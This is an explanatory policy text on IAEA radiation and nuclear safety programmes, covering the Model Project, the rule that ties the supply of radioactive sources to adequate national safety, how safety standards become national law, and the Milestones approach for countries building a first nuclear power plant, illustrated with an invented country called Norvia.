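Caesium-137 takes 30 years to lose half its activity. The Goiânia clinic used its machine for about 14 years before the partnership broke up, and the source still had 69% of its 1971 strength when the two men arrived. Radium-226, which hospitals once used widely, has a half-life of about 1,600 years. The technical cooperation programme now helps countries recover old radium sources. In Curaçao, IAEA experts showed local staff how to remove one from its container and seal it in a steel capsule.

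Few hospitals, and no aid projects, last that long. A technical cooperation project usually ends when the equipment is working and the staff know how to use it. But somebody still has to keep track of the source after the hospital moves, goes bankrupt or replaces the machine, and pay to store or dispose of it. A private clinic imported the Goiânia machine, so the accident was not a failure of aid, but a donated machine ages the same way. The donor creates a duty that lasts for decades and falls by default on a government that may not have budgeted for it.

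A funder can reduce this burden by supplying a linear accelerator, as the IAEA did in Albania. The machine contains no radioactive source for treatment and produces its beam only when switched on, although it needs reliable electricity and skilled maintenance. Where a hospital does need a source, the funder can settle in advance who will take it back. National registers also help, and the IAEA, through its non-binding Code of Conduct on radioactive sources, asks governments to keep them.

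Checking a country's safety arrangements before delivery, as the IAEA began to do in the 1990s, addresses only part of the problem. The Goiânia clinic passed its inspection in 1971, but the machine became dangerous to the public about 14 years later, when its owners left it behind.

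## The Model Project, which made safety a condition of receiving radioactive sources

The IAEA's rule on buying radioactive sources was part of the Model Project on Upgrading Radiation Protection Infrastructure, a programme in which the agency led countries step by step to a working radiation safety system. "Infrastructure" here mostly means a regulator with legal powers, inspectors who use those powers, and laboratories that can measure how much radiation workers receive.

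### Advice that governments did not follow

The IAEA had tried persuasion first. Between 1984 and 1995, its advisory teams carried out more than 60 missions and found widespread weaknesses in national safety systems, according to the IAEA Bulletin of March 2006. Some governments were eager to expand their use of nuclear technology, while others had inherited large amounts of radioactive material from the Soviet Union and had no system for keeping it safe.

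In 1993 the IAEA surveyed the countries in its technical cooperation programme and found that at least 52 lacked adequate radiation protection (Barretto, IAEA Bulletin, 1999). Advisory teams had visited most of the 52 in the previous nine years and told the authorities what to fix. Barretto, an IAEA division director, concluded that governments were not following the advice, and that more assistance alone would not motivate them to build the legal and technical basics.

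Barretto contrasted this result with the $54 million that the IAEA had spent on radiation protection in 97 developing countries. The contrast is a little unfair, because the $54 million covers 1989 to 1998 and the survey took place in 1993. The IAEA was spending about $3.5 million a year before 1994, so perhaps a third of the money had been spent by then. His main point still holds. The IAEA had been funding both nuclear technology and radiation safety in these countries, and a large group of them had accepted the technology without building the capacity to use it safely.

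Poverty does not fully explain the failure. The 52 countries included Niger and Sierra Leone, but also Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which could easily have paid for a few inspectors.

### From six countries to 91

The Model Project entered the technical cooperation programme in 1994 with six countries, and the IAEA planned to help five or six a year. At that rate, helping all 52 countries would have taken about ten years, so in 1996 the IAEA invited every member state with known weaknesses to join, and more than 50 responded. Some accounts date the project from 1994 and others from 1996.

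The number of countries had reached 91 by September 2004, according to *A Proactive Approach for Improving Radiation Safety*. This paper, the most detailed account of the project, is by Mrabit, O'Donnell and Nogueira de Oliveira, who all worked for the IAEA.

The Model Project was cheap. Over ten years the IAEA spent $43.3 million on 16 projects under this heading, which averages about $476,000 for each of the 91 countries, or $48,000 a year. The real cost was higher, since other regional and national projects supported the same work and governments paid for their own staff. Countries that joined early probably received more than the average.

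### Profiles, work plans and milestones

A country joined by making a formal commitment. It had to appoint a National Coordinator with enough authority to make decisions, and provide its own staff and money. The IAEA put a manager in charge of each of five regions.

Agency staff then compiled a profile of the country from mission reports, official letters and other records. It covered the regulator, transport, emergencies, training, and the protection of workers, patients and the public. Staff compared this profile with the Basic Safety Standards (BSS), the international requirements for protecting people from radiation, which the IAEA publishes with the World Health Organization and other bodies. They turned the gaps into a work plan that listed the government's and the IAEA's tasks on an agreed timetable. Work under the plan began only after the government had officially approved it.

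Each plan led through five Model Project milestones:

1. Laws and regulations, a regulator with legal powers, an inventory of sources, and a working system for licensing and inspecting them.
2. Control of the doses that workers receive.
3. Protection of patients in X-ray diagnosis, radiotherapy and nuclear medicine.
4. Protection of the public, including the safe disposal of radioactive waste.
5. Plans and equipment for emergencies.

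The first milestone came first because the others depend on it. A hospital can give its staff badges that record their radiation dose, but without a regulator nobody outside the hospital will look at the readings. The IAEA supplied model laws and regulations that a country could adapt, standard forms for licensing and inspection, and software for keeping the inventory. Its staff also helped draft bills, briefed ministers and members of parliament, and joined training inspections, which aid agencies usually leave to governments.

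The IAEA expected countries to complete all five milestones in five years. They took an average of six years to complete the first, the IAEA Bulletin reported in 2006. The regional managers then relaxed the order and began work on the second milestone while parliaments were still debating the laws.

### Grading an invented country

For most of the project the IAEA recorded progress in words such as "started" or "complete". In 2003 it introduced grades for each criterion:

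- 0: not met
- 1: partially met
- 2: partially met, with an action plan under way
- 3: met

Suppose an invented country called Norvia has been in the project for six years. A simplified assessment of its first milestone might look like this:

| Criterion | Situation in Norvia | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation law | In force and consistent with the BSS | 3 |
| Regulations | In force for all major uses | 3 |
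| Independent regulator with legal powers | Still part of the ministry that runs the hospitals; a bill to separate it is before parliament | 2 |
| Enough qualified staff | Two inspectors where the work needs six, and no plan to hire more | 1 |
| Licensing | Covers hospitals; industrial users are being added on schedule | 2 |
| Inventory of sources | Complete | 3 |
| Inspection | No visits yet | 0 |

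Norvia's average is 2.0 out of 3, even though no inspector has ever visited a hospital there. It has not completed the milestone, because that requires completing all the activities. The separate grades are more useful than the old wording, under which an official might have written only "progressed".

The difference between a 1 and a 2 on the scale is a plan, so Norvia could raise its staffing grade by adopting a recruitment programme before it had recruited anyone. This is useful to a manager who wants to know which countries are making progress, but less useful to someone deciding whether to ship a radioactive source next month, because two countries with equally few inspectors can get different grades.

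### The Conditions for Assistance

The IAEA called its purchase rule the Conditions for Assistance. The agency would approve the purchase of a source only if the country could show, when it asked, that it had adequate safety for the technology it wanted.

Because the test depends on the technology, Norvia might qualify for a weak source used to calibrate instruments but not for a radiotherapy source like the one in Goiânia. The test also applies at the time of the request, so a country that passed once could fail later if its inspectors had left.

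From 1999 to 2003 the IAEA sent peer review missions to 50 participating countries. Four to six foreign experts typically spent several days examining the regulator's work and judging how much the Model Project had improved it. The IAEA Bulletin describes these reviews as directly linked to the supply of sources and as an incentive to meet the main requirements of the BSS. A government had to request the visit, and its request served as a declaration that it was ready.

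### Results in 2004

Mrabit and colleagues give the position at the end of June 2004 for 87 of the 91 countries, leaving out four that had only just joined:

| Part of the first milestone | Share of 87 countries |
|---|---|
| Law that complies with the BSS, in force or nearly so | more than 80% |
| Regulations for the most hazardous uses | more than 75% |
| Inventory of major sources | more than 70% |
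| Effectively independent regulator with legal powers | 65% |
| Enough qualified staff | 60% |
| Working system of notification and licensing | more than half |
| Working inspection of major sources | more than half |

They estimate that about 60% of the countries had completed the whole milestone, a result they call "much lower than originally expected". The true share may be slightly lower, because completion required working inspection and only "more than half" of the countries had it. In November 2004 the IAEA gave its Board a stricter count: 48 of the 87 countries, or 55%, met the essential requirements for both regulation and the protection of workers. The share was 68% in Europe, 63% in Asia and the Pacific, 57% in Latin America and 40% in Africa.

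The table roughly follows the order in which a state builds a regulator, and the numbers fall as the work becomes harder to sustain. Perhaps two dozen countries had a suitable law, or nearly had one, but no working inspection. A small team of lawyers can adapt a model law, and the country only has to pass it once. Inspection needs trained people, vehicles and instruments every year, and somebody willing to shut down a hospital's machine. Brazil had a law and had licensed the Goiânia machine, but still lost track of it.

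The gap had appeared earlier. In 1999 Barretto reported that about 70% of the original countries had reached the first milestone. But when the regional percentages in the same article are weighted by the number of countries, only about half had a working system for notification, licensing and inspection, while about 69% had a law in force. His 70% is much closer to the share with laws than to the share with working systems. The apparent fall from 70% in 1999 to 60% in 2004 is therefore probably not a real decline, also because the IAEA had taken in more than 30 new countries by 2004.

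Countries did fairly well at protecting workers. More than 80% of the 87 countries monitored at least the workers most exposed to radiation, and nearly 80% kept central records of their doses, though only about half monitored the workplace. Most countries still had to complete large parts of the last three milestones, including the protection of patients.

Time in the project seems to have made a large difference. Mrabit and colleagues write that the "vast majority" of the original 52 countries had completed the first two milestones. If that means 40, only eight of the 35 later entrants in the count had done so. Some of the later entrants joined in 2001 with systems that looked more developed, but the IAEA found basic gaps in several of those too.

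The IAEA's own *Bulletin* called these results an "overwhelming success". Mrabit and colleagues, also writing from inside the agency, call the project a success overall but are franker about the timetable. The project failed to meet its original promise of five milestones in five years, but its results look much better when compared with the 1993 survey, which found that none of the 52 countries had adequate protection.

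### Why it took so long

Parliaments were slow, and governments changed while bills were pending. After an election, new ministers might make radiation protection their lowest priority, and regional managers sometimes had to start again with entirely new people. Wars and political crises interrupted work in other countries.

Because budgets were low, governments could not pay inspectors enough to keep them, and regulators kept losing people the IAEA had trained. Several ministries often claimed parts of the same job. Some regulators lacked the independence or legal powers to enforce anything, and others had the powers but no written procedures for using them.

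According to Mrabit and colleagues, the planners had foreseen some of these difficulties but underestimated how long it would take to overcome them. This is fairly discouraging for anyone designing a similar scheme, because better planning would have lengthened the timetable without speeding up the reform.

Lithuania shows what the project could do with a willing government. When the country left the Soviet Union, it had almost no working radiation protection. It began its action plan in 1995 and within a few years had passed laws on radiation protection, nuclear energy and radioactive waste. By 2006, visitors from other small countries were coming to its Radiation Protection Centre to learn from it. The centre's director, Albinas Mastauskas, told the IAEA Bulletin that the IAEA could not help without strong government support. Lithuania also had a large nuclear power plant, so it had more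 reason than most countries to take radiation protection seriously.

### Whether the IAEA ever refused a source

A condition works only if governments believe the funder will enforce it. Barretto, Mrabit and colleagues, and the 2006 *Bulletin* all describe the project at some length, but none mentions a country that was refused a source.

This does not prove that the IAEA never refused. Officials who knew a request would fail may not have submitted it, and agency staff could have discouraged them in private. The IAEA also treats parts of its country profiles as confidential, so it would have had little reason to publicise a refusal.

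The *IAEA Bulletin* offers better signs that the rule delayed deliveries. It explains that regional managers began work early on protecting workers so that some technologies could arrive quickly "once legislative and regulatory issues were resolved". Some equipment was evidently held up until laws were in place. The *Bulletin* also describes the opening of a radiotherapy centre, such as the one in Gezira, Sudan, as typically following several years' work by legislators, regulators and scientists.

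The IAEA probably did not apply the strictest version of the test. Most countries had not finished the milestone on protecting patients by 2004, so requiring it would have kept radiotherapy sources from most participants. According to the *IAEA Bulletin*, countries that achieved "key elements" met the conditions. The phrase may have meant the first two milestones, but the *Bulletin* does not define it.

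The effect of the condition is also hard to separate from the effects of the other changes that came with it. Annual spending on radiation protection doubled between 1994 and 1998, from $3.5 million to $7 million, and expert assignments rose from 200 a year to more than 500. Agency staff were drafting laws with governments instead of sending them reports. Any of these changes could have produced progress on its own. The best argument for the condition is the earlier record, since a decade of free advice had left 52 countries without adequate protection. But the IAEA had no comparison group that received the extra help without the condition.

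The condition applied only to what the IAEA bought. A private clinic could still import a source with its own money, as the one in Goiânia had done, and safety would then depend on whatever national regulator existed. This is a good reason to build the regulator as well as check the site where a donated machine will go.

### The condition and its successors today

In July 2004 the IAEA's internal oversight office, helped by outside experts, completed an evaluation. The evaluation found "clear, measurable, sustainable success" and credited the agency's active approach and governments' commitments, as the Director General reported in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Cooperation in Nuclear, Radiation, Transport Safety* (2004). The evaluators also wanted such projects to have a clear end point. The agency agreed and proposed national and regional projects in each region, with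 more emphasis on self-assessment and on training trainers.

It also proposed that future projects help regulators follow each source from purchase to disposal, look for orphan sources, and control imports and exports. The Model Project had concentrated on preparing countries to receive sources, while these additions deal with what happens to a source afterwards. The Board approved a strengthened programme for 2005–2006, which the IAEA based on the previous ten years' experience.

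Much of this work is now done through Regulatory Infrastructure Development Projects. By the end of 2024 they had worked with regulators in 100 countries, including some that are not IAEA members, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025). They combine safety with security, because in many countries the same small office handles both. The agency also offers regulators an improved version of its software for registering sources. At the end of 2024, 20 countries used it as their main tool, and more than 40 had formally asked for help installing it.

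The purchase rule is still in force, although the G-77 and China have objected to such conditions. *TC Programme Implementation* (2021), an IAEA training session for officials in Asia and the Pacific, states that the agency will not approve the purchase of a radioactive source if the country's safety system is inadequate, or if its entry in the Radiation Safety Information Management System (RASIMS) is missing or out of date. A parallel IAEA session for officials in Europe, also titled *TC Programme Implementation*, gives the same rule.

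The provision on missing data is clever because a government that neglects its paperwork loses access to sources, which gives it a reason to keep the record current. But governments supply much of the information themselves, and they now also have a reason to make it look good.

The rule also seems to leave out linear accelerators, because the agency's current wording covers equipment with radioactive sources. Linear accelerators cannot become orphan sources, but a badly calibrated one can still injure patients.

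In the latest RASIMS figures, 88 of the 112 member states with a published profile (79%) have a regulatory system whose compliance with IAEA standards is rated satisfactory or better, and 12 states improved their profiles within a year. These figures do not measure countries' progress since 2004, because "satisfactory" is a looser test than completing a milestone. They also leave out at least 39 of the 151 countries and territories in the technical cooperation programme, which had no published profile.

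Demand for help with regulation has been rising, and the IAEA attributes this to Rays of Hope, its programme for expanding cancer treatment. It reports that countries in the programme have become more committed to meeting its safety standards. One would expect this if governments build regulators to get radiotherapy, but the agency offers no figures that separate the effect of the purchase rule from that of the extra money and attention.

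Countries still need such help after they have a law and a regulator. The IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025) lists a 2024 course in Accra for new regulators, a February 2025 course in Kingston on regulating radiotherapy, and a March 2025 advisory mission to Bogotá. Ghana, Jamaica and Colombia were among the original 52.

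## How non-binding safety standards enter national law

IAEA safety standards are binding for the IAEA's own operations and for the projects it assists. Otherwise they are recommendations to governments, and they bind other users of radiation only if the government has written them into national law.

### The three levels and their authors

The IAEA describes three levels of standards in *Safety Standards and Security Guidelines*:

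- The Safety Fundamentals, a single document, give one objective, which is to protect people and the environment from harmful radiation, and ten principles.
- Safety Requirements set out what has to be in place to meet that objective, and use the word "shall". The Basic Safety Standards (BSS) belong to this level.
- Safety Guides recommend ways of meeting the requirements, and use the word "should". An equivalent measure will also do.

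The IAEA words its safety requirements so that governments can reuse them in their own regulations. National drafters still have to adapt them, because many do not name the party responsible. For a requirement to keep a record of radioactive sources, for example, the drafter has to decide whether the hospital, the regulator or both must keep it.

IAEA staff and outside experts draft the safety standards. Five committees of national representatives review the drafts, one each for nuclear safety, radiation safety, transport safety, waste safety and emergencies. A Commission on Safety Standards then endorses them. Governments can also send comments, and ONR's *The IAEA's International Safety Standards* explains that Britain's go through the nuclear regulator. The Board of Governors approves the fundamentals and requirements.

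The IAEA says every member state may attend the committees, but a regulator with two inspectors can hardly spare one to read drafts in Vienna. The subjects also tend to be more relevant to countries with large nuclear industries. Most countries in the technical cooperation programme have no nuclear power plant, yet five of the seven drafts that the commission endorsed in the year to June 2025 dealt with nuclear power plants, fuel facilities or the choice of sites for nuclear installations.

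### Where the standards bind

Article III of the IAEA Statute authorises the agency "to provide for the application of these standards to its own operations" and to operations that use what it supplies. The *Fundamental Safety Principles* are "binding" in both cases, but states may adopt them for other activities "at their own discretion".

The IAEA runs laboratories in Vienna, Seibersdorf and Monaco, and employs a regulator to oversee its operations. In autumn 2024, ten senior regulators from ten countries led a review of this regulator against IAEA standards, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024). They found its programme well established, but gave the agency much the same advice it gives poorer countries: to check whether the regulator has enough money and staff, consider formalising its independence, and develop an inspection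 programme.

Each government that receives technical cooperation from the IAEA signs a *Revised Supplementary Agreement Concerning the Provision of Technical Assistance*. Under Article II, the government "shall apply to the operations making use of the technical assistance" the agency's safety standards, "as they may be revised from time to time". Because of that last phrase, Sri Lanka's agreement, signed in September 1979 according to a list from the IAEA (2024), also commits it to standards that the agency has issued since then.

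Under Article V of the current text, equipment belongs to the government once it clears customs, and the government takes on "full and exclusive responsibility" for its use, maintenance, storage and disposal. The government is therefore responsible for a radioactive source before the hospital has installed it. Under the earlier agreement that Britain signed for Hong Kong, which appears in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Revised Supplementary Agreement concerning the provision of Technical Assistance* (1983), ownership normally passed only when the IAEA gave notice that the project was complete.

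The IAEA originally meant to check whether governments kept these promises. *The Agency's Health and Safety Measures* (IAEA, 1960) required a government to report every year on excessive radiation doses in an assisted operation, and to notify the agency of a major incident within 48 hours of detecting it. The agency could inspect the more hazardous operations up to twice a year. The agency revised these rules in 1976, and today's agreements refer to the revised version.

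The agreement provides for arbitration of disputes but not for penalties. The Statute lets the agency take back its equipment, though removing a hospital's only radiotherapy machine would mostly hurt the patients. The IAEA has much more leverage before delivery, which is when it applies its purchase rule for radioactive sources.

### From standard to statute

A government that wants the standards to cover every user has to pass a law. It can start from the model texts that Stoiber, Cherf and colleagues (2010) wrote for the IAEA in *Handbook on Nuclear Law*. An earlier 2003 handbook explained the principles, but officials in countries receiving legislative help wanted actual wording. The 2010 volume has model provisions on setting up, staffing and funding a regulator, and on licensing, inspection, penalties and appeals.

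Stoiber and colleagues warn that no single text fits every country, because a nuclear law must suit the national legal system and the size of the nuclear programme. They also want national laws to be as consistent as possible, since nuclear materials and technology cross borders. These aims are in tension. A country with one radiotherapy centre does not need rules for decommissioning power reactors, but a hurried drafter may find it easier to copy a chapter than to decide what to leave out.

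IAEA staff also work on the drafts directly. In the year to June 2025, they sent written comments on the nuclear legislation of 13 countries and held ten meetings with individual governments to discuss such comments. They ran ten national workshops on nuclear law and nine briefings for officials and members of parliament. The Nuclear Law Institute, a training course in Vienna, taught legislative drafting to 64 people from 59 countries.

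The IAEA has lawyers and technical specialists work together on these projects. It explains that a law written only by scientists may not fit the rest of a country's legal system, while one written without them may miss the particular risks of radiation or needlessly burden its users.

Norvia, the invented country with a full inventory of sources and no inspections, can show how this might work. Its parliament is considering a bill to move the regulator out of the ministry that runs the hospitals. The government sends the draft to the IAEA, which points out that inspectors would have no right to enter private clinics and that the health minister would still control the regulator's budget. Norvia's lawyers fix the first problem and partly fix the second. An election delays the vote by a year, the IAEA briefs the new members, and the bill passes.

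The government then has to staff the new regulator by appointing a director, transferring the two existing inspectors and hiring four more. Hospitals keep their old licences for a transitional period while the regulator reviews them one by one. The *Handbook* has model wording for this period. The inspectors practise alongside foreign colleagues before they visit a hospital on their own. Commenting on the bill took the IAEA a few weeks, but the first inspection depends on salaries that only Norvia's finance ministry can approve.

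Regional projects spread the standards among neighbours. The IAEA project *Strengthening the Regulatory Infrastructure for Radiation Safety* covers 33 countries, from Portugal to Kyrgyzstan. Sixteen of them belong to the European Union, where similar rules are compulsory because governments must turn directives from the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) into national law. Euratom's 2013 directive on radiation protection gave them until February 2018 to do so, and the European Commission can sue governments that fail to comply in the EU's Court of Justice. Several other countries in the project, including Albania, Moldova and Serbia, want to join the EU, so they have a reason to adopt these rules before anyone can enforce them.

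Some governments copy the law of a neighbour that shares their language and legal tradition, or of the country selling them a reactor. Copying is quick, and a supplier's rules will suit the supplier's design. But those rules may be written for a regulator with hundreds of engineers.

### The Code of Conduct as a test of soft law

Soft law means rules that governments promise to follow but are not legally bound by. The Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources is a good test of how much effect such promises have. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved it in September 2003, and the agency published it in 2004. It covers the three most dangerous of the IAEA's five categories of radioactive source, including sources used in radiotherapy.

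Under the Code, each government should have a radiation law, a regulator and a national register of its strongest sources. Before exporting a strong source, a country should make sure, as far as practicable, that the receiving country can manage it safely. This export check extends the idea behind the IAEA's purchase rule to private sales.

A government makes the commitment by writing to the Director General. According to the IAEA, 153 member states, or roughly six in seven, had done so by August 2025. Governments can also commit to two sets of guidance, one on imports and exports and one on disused sources. The number of commitments has risen every year, which the IAEA attributes partly to its efforts to persuade governments.

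The number of letters is weak evidence of safer practice, because a government can easily send one without having a working register. Some countries also publish accounts of what they have done. The *National paper of Canada on the implementation of the Code of Conduct* (CNSC, 2026), from the country's nuclear regulator, covers the three years to December 2025. But Canada has a well-established system, and a government that has lost track of its radioactive sources has little reason to report it.

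The export check is more promising because it does not depend on the importing government's honesty alone. Only a few countries make strong radiotherapy sources. If their regulators blocked exports to countries that could not look after the sources, the Code could have real effects without being binding.

### A treaty without penalties

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which entered into force in October 1996, is binding, but it covers civil nuclear power plants and not radioactive sources in hospitals. Its parties must have a safety law and a regulator with adequate powers and resources. They must also report regularly to meetings where other parties question them. The convention has no fines or other penalties for parties that fail to meet these obligations.

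The Convention on Nuclear Safety had 98 parties in April 2026, 97 states and Euratom, according to the Contracting Parties' *Summary Report* (2026). Joining is voluntary, and Iran, which has a power reactor at Bushehr, has not joined. Thirteen parties submitted no report for that month's review meeting, and 11 did not attend. The summary describes the number of parties that only partly met their reporting and review obligations as "relatively high", and notes the same problem at earlier meetings. The parties responded by strongly encouraging them to take part and asking the IAEA for more training.

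Fifteen countries failed to report, failed to attend, or both, but none of them has a nuclear power plant, so the figures are less alarming than they first appear. Participation was good among the countries with something to review. The parties put 5,481 written questions to one another and answered nearly 99% of them. Bangladesh was a more worrying exception because it was building its first plant and did not answer the questions it received.

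Attendance is a low standard, however, and the treaty has not always changed what governments do. Brazil faced no penalty under the convention for taking 27 years to set up the separate regulator it had promised. But the obligation gave Brazil's federal audit court and other critics a stronger legal argument than a non-binding code would have. The main advantage of a binding treaty seems to be that it helps people inside a country who already want the reform.

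### Laws that look right

Copying a law can also do harm if it makes a country look safe when nothing has changed. The development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for cases where an organisation adopts the outward form of a successful one, and wins approval and money for it, without acquiring the ability to do the work. The term draws on biology, where a harmless snake may be safer because it has the colours of a venomous one.

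Nuclear assistance gives governments a motive to pass safety laws they do not intend to enforce. A suitable law helps a country qualify for radioactive sources, and a foreign expert can check a law from a desk much more easily than check whether inspectors visit hospitals. The 2004 Model Project results, in which far more countries had laws than working inspections, fit this explanation. But the gap could also arise because some countries had only recently passed their laws and were still hiring inspectors. Distinguishing the two explanations would require later figures for the same countries.

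Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock would start from a problem that local officials recognise and develop the rules by solving it. In radiation safety, that might mean sending two people to find every radiotherapy source in the country before anyone drafts a bill. A regulator can work well before its procedures are formalised. The foreign reviewers thought well of the IAEA's own regulator, although it had not yet formally adopted a process for making regulations.

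An inspector can do very little without a law that gives her authority. She cannot enter a private clinic against the owner's wishes, fine it or seal its machine. Her office usually cannot charge licence fees, and the finance ministry may refuse to pay for posts at a body that does not legally exist. She can look for lost radioactive sources if owners cooperate, but she cannot search the premises of an owner who refuses.

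Brazil's experience supports both sides. Its new authority existed only on paper for years, which is close to what the critics describe, but only a law could give it the power to fine and confiscate.

The reply is right about the order of events, but it justifies a law only as a first step. A law that gives the regulator its own income and the right to enter sites is harder to ignore than one that only declares the regulator independent, and the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety called stable funding essential to a regulator's independence. A funder can therefore pay for the drafting early, but it should ask to see inspection reports before it ships a radioactive source.

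## The Milestones approach for countries building a first nuclear power plant

The IAEA can refuse to buy a radiotherapy source for a country without adequate safety measures, but it cannot withhold a nuclear power plant in this way. Governments buy reactors from companies in Russia, South Korea, China and a few other countries, usually on credit, and the IAEA is not a party to the sale. It can only advise governments on what to prepare and in what order.

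That advice is the Milestones approach, which the agency first published in 2007. It is separate from the Model Project milestones. The current edition is the IAEA's *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power* (2024). The guide is expert opinion, not a binding safety standard, though it relies on the IAEA's safety standards throughout. According to a news release distributed by Public (2024), around 30 countries were considering or planning a first plant in August 2024, so the guide has many potential readers.

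### Three phases and 19 issues

| Phase | Main work | Milestone at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Study whether the country should have nuclear power and what it would involve | Ready to make a knowledgeable commitment to a programme |
| 2 | Pass the laws, build up the regulator and the plant's future owner, prepare the site and the grid | Ready to invite bids or negotiate a contract |
| 3 | Sign the contract, then license, build and test the plant | Ready to operate the plant |

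A coordinating committee of ministries, utilities and regulators carries out Phase 1 and writes a report for the government. The first milestone requires only that the government understand the decision it is making, so a government that then decides against nuclear power has still reached it. The IAEA expects the three phases to take at least 10 to 15 years. A nuclear plant commits the country for about a century, including construction, operation, dismantling and waste disposal.

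In each phase the country works on the same 19 issues, which fall roughly into three groups:

- **Government and people:** national position, management, funding and financing, legal framework, regulatory framework, human resource development, and stakeholder engagement.
- **Protection:** nuclear safety, radiation protection, environmental protection, emergency preparedness, nuclear security, safeguards, and radioactive waste management.
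- **Plant and supplies:** electrical grid, site and supporting facilities, nuclear fuel cycle, industrial involvement, and procurement.

The IAEA warns that neglecting any one of them may lead to costly delays or cause the project to fail. Even a mundane issue like the electrical grid can determine whether a programme succeeds. A grid has trouble keeping its frequency steady if it suddenly loses more than 10% of its capacity, which can happen when a large reactor shuts down. If Norvia, the invented country from earlier sections, had 3,000 megawatts of capacity, a standard 1,000-megawatt reactor would be a third of that. Norvia would have to enlarge its grid, connect it to its neighbours' grids or buy a much smaller reactor, and it should find this out in Phase 1.

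### The regulator, phase by phase

Norvia's regulator has six inspectors who visit hospitals. In Phase 1 it doesn't need to know much about reactors, but it should sit on the coordinating committee. The committee has to plan a regulator that can handle nuclear power, by expanding the existing one or creating another, and should identify people who could run it.

Early in Phase 2, parliament passes a full nuclear law and the government sets up the regulator. The law has to make the regulator independent of everyone who promotes or operates nuclear plants. Rules that could affect the choice of reactor come first, and the rules on siting, design and construction go into the bid documents or the contract talks. By the end of the phase, the regulator should have enough competent staff to approve a site, review a reactor design and inspect construction.

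In Phase 3 the regulator reviews the preliminary safety analysis, the technical case that this design will be safe on this site. If the case is good enough, the regulator issues a construction licence and sends inspectors to watch the work. Before the first fuel arrives, it must be ready to carry out its role in an emergency. Before the plant starts up, it must check that the operators meet its training requirements, and by the end of the phase it needs a programme for inspecting a working reactor.

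The IAEA acknowledges that in some countries the regulator has fallen behind the rest of the programme. One likely reason is money, because the government has to pay for the regulator's skilled staff years before the plant sells any electricity.

The agency also accepts that a new regulator may need substantial help from consultants and experienced foreign regulators, often those of the country selling the reactor. This is realistic, since few newcomers could start without it. But outside help makes the second milestone harder to judge, because a regulator with good consultants may look ready before its own staff can tell whether their advice is right.

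### How an INIR visit works

A government can ask the IAEA to review its progress in an Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR). The government must first evaluate itself on all 19 issues. A team of IAEA staff and foreign experts then reads the self-evaluation and supporting documents and spends about a week questioning the officials responsible.

The team checks the country against a list of conditions for the relevant phase and judges whether each one still requires significant action, minor action or none. It recommends action where something important is missing, suggests improvements, and identifies good practices that other countries could copy. The government and the IAEA then agree on a work plan, and a smaller team may return to see what has changed.

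Zambia had such a visit in the first week of November 2026. The team had four IAEA staff and five experts from Egypt, Kenya, Morocco, Russia and South Africa, according to World Nuclear News' *Zambia planning for development of nuclear energy* (2026). The team recommended that Zambia strengthen its coordination and legal framework, finish the studies behind its national strategy, and work out how much money and how many people each phase would need. It praised Zambia for learning from other African countries how to turn its Radiation Protection Authority into a nuclear regulator.

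Jordan hosted the first INIR visit in 2009, and by 2017 the IAEA had reviewed 16 newcomer countries. First visits to Saudi Arabia, Uzbekistan, Estonia and others have since brought the number of countries to more than 25. El Salvador's visit in May 2026 was the first in Central America (Dalton, 2026, *IAEA Completes First INIR Mission In Central America*). The agency counts 19 visits between the 2015 and 2024 editions of its guide. Including earlier and later ones, the total number of visits is probably around 40.

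An INIR team does not pass or fail the country it visits. The government chooses when to invite the team and can ask the IAEA not to publish the report. Some of the experts come from countries that sell reactors, and IAEA members have asked the agency to make sure this gives no one a commercial advantage, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Agency's Activities related to Nuclear Science, Technology and Applications* (2025). Still, a minister who wants to know what the country still lacks gets a fairly complete list from people with no stake in the ministry.

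The agency also helps with the follow-up. It assigns each country a team of staff from across its departments, and in the year to mid-2025 it trained 797 people from 52 countries in the approach.

### The United Arab Emirates and Türkiye

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Türkiye agreed to buy their first reactors within five months of each other, but Türkiye separated its nuclear regulator from the body promoting nuclear power almost nine years after the UAE did.

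| Step | United Arab Emirates | Türkiye |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator separate from the promoter | Autumn 2009 | July 2018 |
| Agreement on the first reactors | December 2009 | May 2010 |
| First INIR visit | January 2011 | November 2013 |
| Construction licence for the first reactor | July 2012 | April 2018 |

The UAE published its nuclear policy in April 2008. In autumn 2009 it passed a nuclear law that created the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation, and on 27 December it ordered four reactors from a South Korean consortium. The regulator was created only about three months before the order, and the companies had submitted their bids before the law was passed. Strictly speaking, the UAE invited bids before it had reached the second milestone.

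This did little harm because the regulator caught up before construction. The UAE could afford to hire experienced foreigners, including its first head of regulation, William Travers, who had been the top staff official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The regulator reviewed the application for the first two reactors for about 18 months before it licensed construction.

The regulator was also prepared to make the government wait. Builders finished the first reactor in 2018, but the regulator did not issue an operating licence until February 2020, largely because the operating company was not ready. The plant supplied its first electricity in August 2020, 12 years after the policy. In May 2026, a drone strike cut the outside power supply to one reactor, and an IAEA mission found that the response was effective, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response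 was effective* (2026).

Türkiye signed an agreement with Russia in May 2010 for the Russian state company Rosatom to build, own and operate four reactors at Akkuyu, on the Mediterranean coast. Türkiye's regulator at the time was its Atomic Energy Authority, which also promoted nuclear technology, as Brazil's CNEN did. The INIR team that visited in 2013 advised the country to strengthen its regulatory body. The Atomic Energy Authority was still the regulator when it licensed construction in April 2018, and builders poured the first concrete the next day. The government created a separate regulator three months later, and parliament passed a full nuclear regulation law in 2022.

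The body that judged Akkuyu's safety case for construction also had the job of promoting nuclear technology, and its replacement inherited a project already under way. By then, changing the design would have been very expensive. None of this shows that Akkuyu is unsafe. The UAE's regulator was young and relied heavily on foreigners, but it was in place before the concrete was poured.

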